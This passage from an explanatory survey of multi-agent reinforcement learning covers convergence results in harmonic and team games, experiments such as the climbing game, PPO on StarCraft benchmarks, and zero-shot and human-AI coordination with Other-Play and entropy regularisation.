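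The learning results concern follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), a family of no-regret algorithms. Each player adds up what each of its actions would have earned so far and favours those with the highest totals, with a penalty that keeps the player from settling on one action too quickly. Legacci and colleagues prove that in continuous time, from almost any starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they started infinitely often. They never converge, even though they have almost no regret.

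*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025), however, proves that with even slight noise, FTRL in harmonic games drifts towards the boundary, where players give some actions almost no probability.

Legacci and colleagues proved that optimistic FTRL does converge to the set of equilibria from any start if the learning rates are small enough, and they conjectured that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved that rate in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* for games that meet a regularity condition, which always holds if each player's payoff is a sum of two-player interactions. They also proved that plain FTRL moves away from equilibrium geometrically in games with such payoffs.

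The new theorem allows many equilibria and identifies which one the players reach from a given start. But the constant in the convergence rate depends on the game and the starting policies, and can be very small. The theorem also assumes that the players know the exact expected payoff of each of their actions and that the game has only one round. The result is encouraging for reinforcement learners but does not apply to them directly, because they estimate payoffs from samples in a game with many states.

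A harmonic part does not by itself make learners cycle. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) studies N agents who each choose one of K priority levels. These games are not exact potential games, but every improving move raises the mover's level. If agents move one at a time, and only when they strictly gain, they stop after at most N(K − 1) moves, or 40 for ten agents with five levels. The harmonic part changes the size of the gains but never their direction. Likewise, the own-points corridor has both a harmonic part and a weighted potential.

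### A team against an adversary

The minimax theorem treats each side as a single player who can choose any probability distribution over its options. A team whose members randomise separately can't produce every distribution over their joint actions.

Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins a point from the adversary if all three choices match. If the teammates could share a hidden coin toss, they would both choose 0 or both choose 1, and win half the time whatever the adversary did. If they randomise separately, they can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time, by each choosing 0 half the time. But if the adversary has to commit first, the team can win at least half the time. Without the shared coin, the order of commitment therefore matters, and the game has no single minimax value.

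The other benefits disappear too. It is an equilibrium for both teammates to always choose 0 and the adversary to always choose 1, because neither teammate can produce a match alone. The team earns 0 in this equilibrium, compared with 1/4 in the one where all three randomise evenly.

A team's team-maxmin value is the best payoff it can guarantee without correlating its members' actions. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) cites von Stengel and Koller's 1997 proof that no equilibrium is better for the team. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that, with n players including the adversary and m actions each, correlation can multiply the guaranteed payoff by m^(n−2). Four teammates with ten actions each could win one time in ten if they shared a random number, but only one time in 10,000 otherwise.

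When both sides are teams, each would rather commit last. Schulman and Vazirani show in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* that, for teams of k players with two actions each, the advantage of committing last can reach 2(1 − 2^(1−k)), which is 0 for single players, 1 for pairs and almost 2 for large teams.

A team that trains together could store shared random numbers for later use, but these may not be enough in games with several steps and private observations. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes a correlation device, which only sends the teammates recommendations, from a communication device, to which they also report what they have seen.

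Teammates can at least find an equilibrium efficiently without either device. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm in which each teammate takes a separate policy gradient step, then the adversary plays a best response. After many repetitions, a linear program is used to find an equilibrium policy for the adversary. The running time is polynomial and depends on the sum of the players' action counts, not their product. The algorithm also works if the teammates have different rewards with a shared potential.

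This method computes an equilibrium more than it models independent learning, because the adversary must compute best responses and the last step needs a linear program. The equilibrium may also be far from the team-maxmin equilibrium. In the matching game, suppose each teammate chooses 0 with probability 95% and the adversary chooses 1. Either teammate would gain less than 0.05 by switching, so this is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05. The team wins one time in 400, although it could guarantee a one-in-four chance of winning.

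Convergence is harder still when two teams oppose each other. *Teamwork makes von Neumann work* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Panageas, 2021) shows that in some two-team games the plain gradient, optimistic gradient and extragradient methods all fail to reach an equilibrium, even on average.

Donmez and colleagues let teammates' actions become correlated through play. Each agent responds to its teammates' last actions and to the average past behaviour of the other teams, and only one member of each team may change its action at a time. Average play approaches a team-Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain much by having all its members change their play together. The remaining error is at most τ log |A|, where τ sets how randomly agents respond and |A| is the number of joint actions. With τ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.10 in the matching game, so the team's average play would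 win at least 39% of the time against any fixed choice by the adversary.

That guarantee assumes an adversary who responds to averages. If both teammates have just chosen 0, at least one of them will choose 0 again, so an adversary who watches the last move cannot lose by choosing 1.

### Correlated policies in general-sum games

With mixed interests, Nash equilibrium is often an unrealistic goal for learning. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is uncoupled, meaning that each player's behaviour does not depend on the others' payoffs. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a more realistic target. In one-round games, if every player's regret vanishes, the record of their joint play approaches such an equilibrium, because no player would have done better with a single fixed action.

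States complicate this argument because a different action would have led to different states, where the other agents' policies were changing too. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are also hard to compute, so the positive results use policies that vary over time.

V-learning is the best-known example. Each agent keeps a value estimate and a no-regret rule for every state and time step, and uses only its own actions and rewards. To carry out the final policy, the agents draw a common random index into their training history and replay what they did then. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, point out that V-learning is not strictly independent because of this shared draw. V-learning also gives no guarantee about how well agents do while they learn. A later algorithm, SPoCMAR, runs in polynomial time but needs shared random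 bits during learning as well.

Yorulmaz and colleagues remove shared randomness from the learning phase. In games that last H steps, their agents reach an error of order T^(−3/(3H+1)) after T episodes, if each agent learns the exact values of its own actions after every episode. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes in a one-step game and about 1,300 times as many in a ten-step game.

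Discounting lets agents ignore the distant future, which reduces the time needed to quasi-polynomial. Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate equilibrium that mixes only a modest number of independent joint policies, the kind that a record of independent learning provides.

Legacci and colleagues note that a coarse correlated equilibrium may include dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. An agent compares following all its recommendations only with always playing one fixed action, so a dominated action can survive in a pattern that is good overall. A full correlated equilibrium rules this out by letting agents reconsider after each recommendation. To reach one, agents need vanishing swap regret, a stronger property that compares each action with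 its best replacement. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often credit ordinary no-regret self-play with reaching this stronger equilibrium.

### Games that nearly have a potential

Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, aim for approximate Nash equilibria instead. They call Φ a Markov near-potential function with closeness κ if

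|ΔΦ − ΔVᵢ| ≤ κ‖πᵢ′ − πᵢ‖

whenever agent i alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′. Unlike the number α used earlier, the allowed mismatch shrinks with the size of the change. This keeps the gradients of Φ and Vᵢ close together, which is what a learner taking small steps needs.

A joint policy that maximises Φ is an equilibrium to within κ√(2S), where S is the number of states. As with α, every finite game has some finite κ, so this guarantee is useful only when κ is small. In matching pennies the smallest possible κ is √2, which gives a tolerance of 2. No player can gain more than 2 by switching policy in that game, so every joint policy is an equilibrium to within this tolerance.

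Their learners see only the state and their own rewards. Each updates its action values quickly and moves its policy slowly towards the action that currently looks best. The policies converge to the set of policies whose potential Φ is at least as high as the lowest Φ of any approximate equilibrium. If some equilibrium has a low potential, this set can be large and include many policies that are not close to any equilibrium. If there are finitely many equilibria and Φ is sufficiently regular, the policies end up near a single equilibrium. The proof assumes that every state can follow every other in one step whatever the agents do, so it does not cover the corridor.

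None of these results guarantees high joint welfare. In the 10-and-1 team game, two agents who always choose B have no regret and are also in a coarse correlated equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has κ = 0, the best possible score for a near-potential game, but mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium and its only coarse correlated equilibrium.

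## Experiments with agents trained together

The convergence theorems for games with aligned interests show that independent learners reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Experiments can measure how often learners reach the best one. They can also test algorithms that no theorem covers, such as those that train neural networks on partial views of a video game.

### The climbing game

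Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared Q-learners that ignore the other agents with Q-learners that estimate the value of each joint action. Researchers still use one of their test cases, the climbing game. It is a one-round team game in which East picks the row, West picks the column and both receive the number in the cell:

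| | West plays a | West plays b | West plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **East plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **East plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **East plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team does best when both agents choose a, which earns 11. But, as in Garrido-Merchán's three-action game, a partner that is still exploring makes the safest action look best. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, calculates that against a partner choosing at random, East averages −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. West averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore learn to prefer c, which earns the team 5.

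This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke's *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2016) defines it as a preference for a worse equilibrium over the best one, which arises because each agent's part in the worse equilibrium does better when the other agents act arbitrarily. The outcome worth 5 doesn't quite fit that definition, because it is not an equilibrium. If West reliably plays c, East can earn 6 by switching to b. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls's *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how the team can then climb from 5 to 6 to 7 as East moves from c to b and West follows.

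The climb depends on how much the agents still explore. East prefers b to c only if West chooses at random less than 12% of the time, and West then switches to b only if East chooses at random less than about 8% of the time. The climb ends at a payoff of 7, with both agents choosing b. This is an equilibrium, and if only one agent switches to a, the team's payoff falls by 37 points.

Wei and Luke write that relative overgeneralisation needs at least three actions per agent, which is true with two agents, but with more agents two actions are enough. With two agents and two actions, both agents could prefer the worse outcome on average only if its reward were higher than the best outcome's, which is impossible. In the earlier team game, where eight agents received a reward of 10 only if all of them chose A, agents that started with a 50% chance of choosing A all learned B because of relative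 overgeneralisation.

### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

Matignon and colleagues ran plain Q-learning on the climbing game 500 times, and it found the optimum in 16% of trials. Most remedies make agents give less weight to bad results, on the theory that a partner's exploration often causes them.

Distributed Q-learning, the optimistic rule described earlier, ignores bad results. Hysteretic Q-learning uses two learning rates, a larger one for results that are better than expected and a smaller one for results that are worse. If bad results move East's estimates a tenth as much as good ones, then against a random partner the estimates settle at around 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, so a looks best.

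Agents that use lenient learning start out optimistic and gradually become realistic. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature that falls by 0.5% whenever the agent uses the action, and the agent ignores fewer bad results as the temperature falls. With the default settings, it takes a bad result into account 2% of the time at first and 95% of the time after 1,000 uses of the action.

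Random rewards can mislead optimists, as noted earlier. In one variant of the climbing game, both agents choosing b earns either 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7 but the best result beats 11. In another variant, every outcome is random. Wei and Luke ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each version, and these are the shares of runs that found the optimum:

| Algorithm | Fixed rewards | One random outcome | All outcomes random |
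|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Optimistic (distributed) | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

Matignon and colleagues found the same pattern with different numbers. When one outcome was random, their optimistic learners succeeded in 7% of trials and their hysteretic learners in 82%. When all outcomes were random, the hysteretic learners never succeeded. The two studies used different settings and amounts of training.

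Wei and Luke tuned each algorithm separately for each game, so leniency's apparent clear win may overstate how well it would do without that tuning. The parameter that controls how long a lenient agent stays optimistic ranged from 10 to 10 million across the three versions. An engineer who didn't already know the payoffs would have trouble choosing a value.

Plain Q-learning is sensitive to tuning too. Matignon and colleagues tested it on a game in which two agents earn 10 if both choose a or both choose c, but lose 100 if one chooses a and the other c. The agents chose almost at random at first, and their choices became less random as a parameter shrank. When the parameter shrank by 10% per round, they never found an optimum. They found one 97% of the time when it shrank by 0.3% per round, but only 73% of the time at 0.2%.

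Ignoring bad results can also do harm. In one of Wei and Luke's games, which has several states, random transitions cause relative overgeneralisation. Plain Q-learning solved the game in 53% of runs, compared with 23% for optimistic learners and 27% for hysteretic ones. Lenient learners solved it in 73%.

More agents make exploration noisier. If each agent explores 5% of the time, at least one agent is exploring 10% of the time in a pair and 40% of the time in a group of ten. When Matignon and colleagues tested a larger penalty game with random rewards, plain Q-learning succeeded in every trial with two agents, 98% of trials with three, and 6% with four. The success rate of hysteretic learning fell from 99% with two agents to 14% with four.

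### The climbing game with neural networks

These algorithms store their estimates in tables. To test whether the remedies still work with neural networks, Palmer and colleagues turned the climbing game into a grid world. Two firefighters each pick up a piece of equipment and then put out a fire together. An explosive device, an extinguisher and a fire blanket correspond to actions a, b and c. The reward is 0.8 for two explosives, 0.6 for two extinguishers, 0.4 for two blankets and −1 for an explosive with an extinguisher.

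Palmer and colleagues trained each algorithm 30 times in each of two layouts. In one, the firefighters can watch each other choose, and in the other they choose in separate rooms. Mildly optimistic hysteretic learners, which gave bad results 70% or 90% of the weight of good ones, found the optimum in many runs when they could watch each other, but only twice in separate rooms. An agent that sees its partner pick up an explosive can do the same, so what the agents observe can matter as much as the learning rule.

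Hysteretic learners that were more optimistic coped with separate rooms when rewards were fixed, but random rewards often misled them. Lenient learners did better with random rewards but struggled in separate rooms when every outcome was random. They also had limited success when ten civilians wandered around the grid and blocked the paths.

Palmer and colleagues proposed a different remedy, negative update intervals. For each piece of equipment, an agent keeps a range of total rewards that it treats as normal for a coordinated episode. The bottom of the range starts at the best total so far and slowly falls. The agent discards any episode whose total is below this bound or more than one standard deviation below the recent average. This keeps a mismatch worth −1 from lowering its estimate for the explosive, while still including low rewards due to ordinary chance. The method consistently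 reached the optimum in both layouts with fixed rewards and with one random outcome, but a couple of runs faltered in the layout with separate rooms when all outcomes were random.

This success depends on two pieces of prior knowledge. The designers programmed the algorithm to sort episodes by equipment, which in effect gave it the location of the climbing game within the grid. The method also assumes that the worst reward for a coordinated outcome is higher than the penalty for a mismatch.

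### PPO on StarCraft

Larger benchmarks don't come with a payoff table, so researchers compare algorithms with one another instead of with a known optimum. For several years the main such benchmark was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings.

Two of the standard algorithms for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge are versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward and makes the updates less noisy. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent has its own critic. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic, which makes it a form of centralised training with decentralised execution. Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues applied IPPO to the benchmark in "Is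 Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?" (2020). Chao Yu and colleagues published "The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games" in 2022.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared the two algorithms on SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the benchmark. They trained each with a memoryless network, which sees only the current observation, and with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The table shows the median gain in return from adding memory and from centralising the critic on five of the twelve maps:

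| Map | Gain from memory | Gain from a centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Redesigned map, 5 units | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Redesigned map, 20 units | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Memory helped these agents more than a centralised critic did on all twelve maps, although learning independently, without that critic, still lowered performance on most of them. The comparison doesn't measure how far either algorithm was from the best joint policy.

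The redesigned maps come from SMACv2, which Benjamin Ellis and colleagues released in 2023 after finding a flaw in the original benchmark. On many of the original maps, agents could ignore everything they saw and succeed with a memorised sequence of moves, based only on the number of steps since the battle began. SMACv2 randomises the starting positions so that the same sequence no longer suits every battle, and tries to make agents depend on information that only their teammates can see.

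### Agents that saw nothing

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a small game to study how agents succeed without observations. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. They share a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent normally sees its two neighbours' previous actions, but "blind" agents see nothing, not even the time or their own past actions.

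All four agents learned with IPPO, in ten separate runs. Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of them with partners that followed a fixed cycle of actions, starting from a random point in each episode:

| Agents | Trained together | With two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, memoryless | 9.23 | 4.62 |

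The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the team could agree on a convention. If every agent always plays the same action, everyone can predict it without looking. This convention is an equilibrium and a team optimum, since the predictions are perfect. Similarly, the corridor team's best plan with private labels is a fixed order of crossing that ignores the labels.

The agents that could see also relied mainly on conventions. Their actions had little statistical connection to their observations, and they lost as much as the blind agents when their partners changed. But when Tessera and colleagues trained new agents with the two cycling partners from the start, recurrent agents learned to work out where each partner was in its cycle. Memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. By the four senses of "safe", the original teams settled near a good equilibrium but could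 not cope with new partners.

Conventions also work in some established benchmarks. In MaBrax, separate agents control different parts of a simulated robot's body, and the team earns reward for moving forward. Blind agents still earned non-trivial returns on some of the robots.

### Testing 37 scenarios

In the 2026 study, Tessera and colleagues examined how often popular benchmarks reward agents for handling the hard parts of Dec-POMDPs, such as remembering past observations and responding to what teammates know. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, on 37 scenarios from seven suites. They used ten random seeds for each combination and tuned the settings for each scenario.

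The experiments tested whether memory was useful by comparing recurrent and memoryless agents trained with the same algorithm and seed. Memory counted as useful only if the recurrent agents received significantly more reward and their actions depended on their history as well as the current observation.

The other tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the measure of private information asks how much agent i's history τⁱ and observation oⁱ help to predict agent j's action, beyond what j's own history and observation already reveal:

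I(τⁱ, oⁱ ; aʲ | τʲ, oʲ)

Two further measures test for coordination. One checks whether agents' actions at the same step are linked in a way their current observations don't explain. The other checks whether one agent's past helps predict another's next action.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be positive even when no connection exists. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which keeps their frequencies but breaks their connection to everything else. They counted a property as present if its estimate exceeded the average for shuffled data, for any agent under any of the training methods. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each test:

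| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Same-step coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple particle games) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robots) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked (shared kitchen) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
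| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Only MPE passed every test in every scenario. In one of its games, a speaker that cannot move knows which landmark is the goal and must guide a listener to it through a narrow message channel. One agent's past influenced another's actions more here than anywhere else in the suite, and memory raised the return by 14.8 points. In a second game, agents spread out to cover different landmarks without communicating.

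Memory helped in 43% of scenarios, but that figure depends heavily on which suites are included. Overcooked and its successor account for 16 of the 21 scenarios where memory did not help. The five original Overcooked kitchens are fully observable, so in principle a memoryless policy can be optimal there. Without those five, memory helped in half of the scenarios.

When memory fails to help, the task may not need it, or the algorithm may not have learned to use it. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and have to infer their own from clues. Tessera and colleagues concluded in 2025 that agents could solve their version without any notion of history, and noted that the observations included the whole discard pile, which is itself a kind of record. In 2026 they attributed the same result to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of recurrent networks. In MaBrax, recurrent agents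 controlling the ant robot scored about 1,000 points lower than memoryless ones. A perfectly trained recurrent agent could have ignored its memory and done at least as well, so a gap like this comes from the training rather than the task.

The result for private information is harder to interpret, because the quantity in the formula should be exactly zero for these agents. Each agent chooses its action using only its own history and observation, so once both are fully known, a teammate's add no information about that action. The positive estimates most likely arise because a calculation from limited samples cannot fully account for what the agent already knows, which makes a teammate's view of the same events seem informative. Shuffling the actions does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation. The measure may still track how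 information is divided among agents, since the share of scenarios that passed rose from 20% in Overcooked to 82% in OvercookedV2, which hides information by design. But 26 of 37 is not a count of the tasks that require agents to use their teammates' private information. The measure of coordination over time avoids the problem by leaving out the agent's current observation, through which a teammate's past can affect its action.

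Tessera and colleagues note that all their measures describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results. The study is good evidence of what common algorithms do on tasks that researchers often choose, but it cannot establish what Dec-POMDPs require as a class, or even what the best policy in one of these scenarios would look like. A claim about every game in a class needs a proof, though one counterexample can refute it. For example, the climbing game refutes the claim that independent Q-learners always find the optimum of a team game, however often they succeed on StarCraft maps.

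### Why success on benchmarks is compatible with NEXP-completeness

Ordinary algorithms do well on many benchmarks that researchers describe as Dec-POMDPs, even though Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete. The hardness result concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so it doesn't rule out good performance on the handful of fixed problems in a benchmark.

Some of these problems have good policies that are very simple. In a five-step task, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has more than two billion deterministic policies. Only 32 of them are fixed sequences of actions, and 8 depend only on the latest observation. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies, of which 1,024 are pairs of fixed sequences. If one of those 1,024 pairs does well, learners can succeed without searching the rest.

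In the prediction game, almost any convention works as long as everyone follows it. This shortcut isn't available in the tiling problems from the hardness proof, where the agents' convention has to be a complete legal tiling of an enormous grid, and there may be only one such tiling or none at all.

Another difference is that the hardness result is about finding the best joint policy, while benchmarks measure only the return agents achieve. In the climbing game, the payoff table shows that a team earning 5 could have earned 11. Nobody has computed the best joint policy for the robots in MaBrax, so a high return there doesn't show that the agents found it.

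## Tests with unfamiliar partners and opponents

Most of the experiments so far scored agents with their training partners. Each agent had adapted to those partners, so a high score is no evidence that it would work with others. In the prediction game, for example, replacing two of the four agents roughly halved the return. The fourth sense of "safe" therefore needs its own test.

For teams, the usual test is cross-play. Researchers train several teams separately, swap members between them and score the mixed teams. If π and ρ are joint policies for two agents, their cross-play score averages the two possible swaps:

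XP(π, ρ) = ½[J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

Here J is the expected return and π₁ is the first agent's half of π. The self-play score, J(π₁, π₂), is the return when agents keep their own partners.

In the corridor team, one pair learned to let East go first and another learned to let West go first. Swapping partners between them produces the mixed pair that jams at every step and scores −100, and another that waits forever and scores 0. The average cross-play score is −50, compared with self-play scores of 29 and 28.

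### Two kinds of stranger

In zero-shot coordination, independent designers agree on a learning algorithm but not on any conventions. They train their agents separately, and the agents then play together with no time to adapt. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem and gave the example of self-driving cars from different firms meeting in traffic.

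In ad hoc teamwork, which Stone and colleagues described in 2010, an agent joins teammates that may be people or may have learned by a different method. The agent can often learn about them during play. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the definition allows teammates to have different rewards, but that the vast majority of existing work gives everyone the same reward.

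### Levers and symmetric conventions

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

A pair that trains together can score 1 by settling on any of the nine 1-point levers. Nothing in the game distinguishes these levers, so another pair is equally likely to settle on any of them. If agents from two such pairs meet, they choose the same lever one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Giving both agents the same reward does not help, because all nine conventions earn the same amount. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers can single out, but a pair that maximises its own score never chooses it.

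Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the training objective. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two 1-point levers. Instead of J(π₁, π₂), the agents maximise

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random symmetry. In practice, the algorithm gives each agent its own random relabelling in every training episode. A convention of pulling one particular 1-point lever is now worth only 0.11, while the 0.9 lever is still worth 0.9, because no symmetry moves it.

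Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, the card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Players give limited hints about colour or number and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for at most 25 points. Renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged. The researchers started from SAD, a strong existing algorithm, and trained 12 pairs with each of four methods:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
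|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the difference shows up only when agents swap partners. In one mismatch between SAD agents, the first player hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card" and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

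The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable, and it improved cross-play more than Other-Play did, so colour symmetry cannot be the whole explanation. One agent trained with Other-Play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours does not change that convention, so Other-Play does not discourage it. Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries in advance.

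These tests paired agents from different runs of the same code (some with different network sizes), whereas independent designers would write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters with 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in implementation details. They discarded 11 that played badly even with their own partners. The other 11 averaged 4.89 in cross-play within a version and 4.85 between versions. This is reassuring for Other-Play, but the test covered only one game, Yokai, and one base algorithm, and a single team wrote all the versions.

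### Independent learners with more randomness

A standard single-agent algorithm can also do very well in cross-play. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi agents with independent PPO. PPO normally includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for choosing randomly. The researchers raised this bonus during training, and afterwards made each agent always take its most probable action.

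| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, which a much more specialised method had set.

A small game shows why randomness helps. Two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn 1 if either chooses C. Against a partner who chooses at random, A and B each average 1/3 and C earns 1. The entropy bonus keeps partners close to random during training, so both agents learn C, which works with any unfamiliar partner. The relative overgeneralisation that causes problems in the climbing game is useful here.

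Forkel and colleagues prove that, in any Dec-POMDP, a large enough entropy bonus leads every starting policy to the same final policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The theorem assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a policy stored as a table. An earlier version also covered noisy updates, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof.

A policy can be compatible with everyone else's and still score poorly. In the lever game, a nearly random partner pulls every lever about equally often, so a 1-point lever earns about 0.10 on average and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. Agents with a large entropy bonus therefore favour the 1-point levers, but they cannot choose among the nine and average 0.11 even with their own partners, whereas Other-Play would have earned 0.9.

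In another example from Forkel and colleagues, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can either quit for 1 point or accept a points deduction to show the pet to Bob, who wins 10 points for naming it correctly and loses 10 for naming it wrongly. If the deduction is 3 points, showing the pet beats quitting as long as Bob answers correctly more than 70% of the time. If it is 8, Bob must be right more than 95% of the time, and an agent with a large entropy bonus is not that reliable. Alice therefore learns to quit, although showing the pet would earn 2 points if Bob answered correctly. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that agents could hardly learn.

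### People as partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in one kitchen and share a reward of 20 points for each soup they deliver, so this is a team game. Both see the whole kitchen, so hidden information cannot explain a failure.

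The researchers trained some agents in self-play and others in a population of agents that all learned together. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used half of that data to train a network to imitate the players. They then trained a third kind of agent with this imitator as its partner. They trained a second imitator on the other half of the data and used it as a test partner.

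The agents trained only with other agents did extremely well with their own partners, but with the test imitator they struggled to match an agent that simply copied people. Agents trained with the first imitator did much better. The pattern was the same but weaker when 60 people played. The agent trained with an imitator scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

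The failures seemed to come from partners following different conventions. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and stood waiting for a soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, it would walk only one way round a loop and kept colliding with people until they gave way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker with real people because they learned the agent's habits and worked around them.

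A different explanation is that an unfamiliar partner leads the agent into situations it never met in training, which would be a problem for a single-agent learner too. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but proposed testing it by training one agent on many kitchens. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of the cross-play gap in the original kitchens to this poor coverage of situations during training, and concludes that the original game is inadequate for testing zero-shot coordination.

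*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) then carried out roughly the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, drawing kitchens from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. An agent trained only in self-play, but on many layouts, cooperated better with people than agents trained with many partners. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both partners and layouts, and their method outperformed all those they compared it with when tested with new partners in new kitchens. Clashing conventions are therefore only part of the problem in Overcooked.

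*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies kitchens where the partner is often out of view. Its agent infers where the partner is and what it tends to do, and had the highest average score on all three of the paper's benchmarks. Researchers usually design their own test partners, as *JaxAHT* (2026) points out, so rankings like these are hard to compare between papers.

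### Hanabi with human-like partners

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two programs. With an Other-Play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a larger test. They trained human-like agents on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi site and used them as partners for other programs. Over 1,000 games each, the programs averaged:

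| Method | Score with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 |
| Training with an imitator of 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
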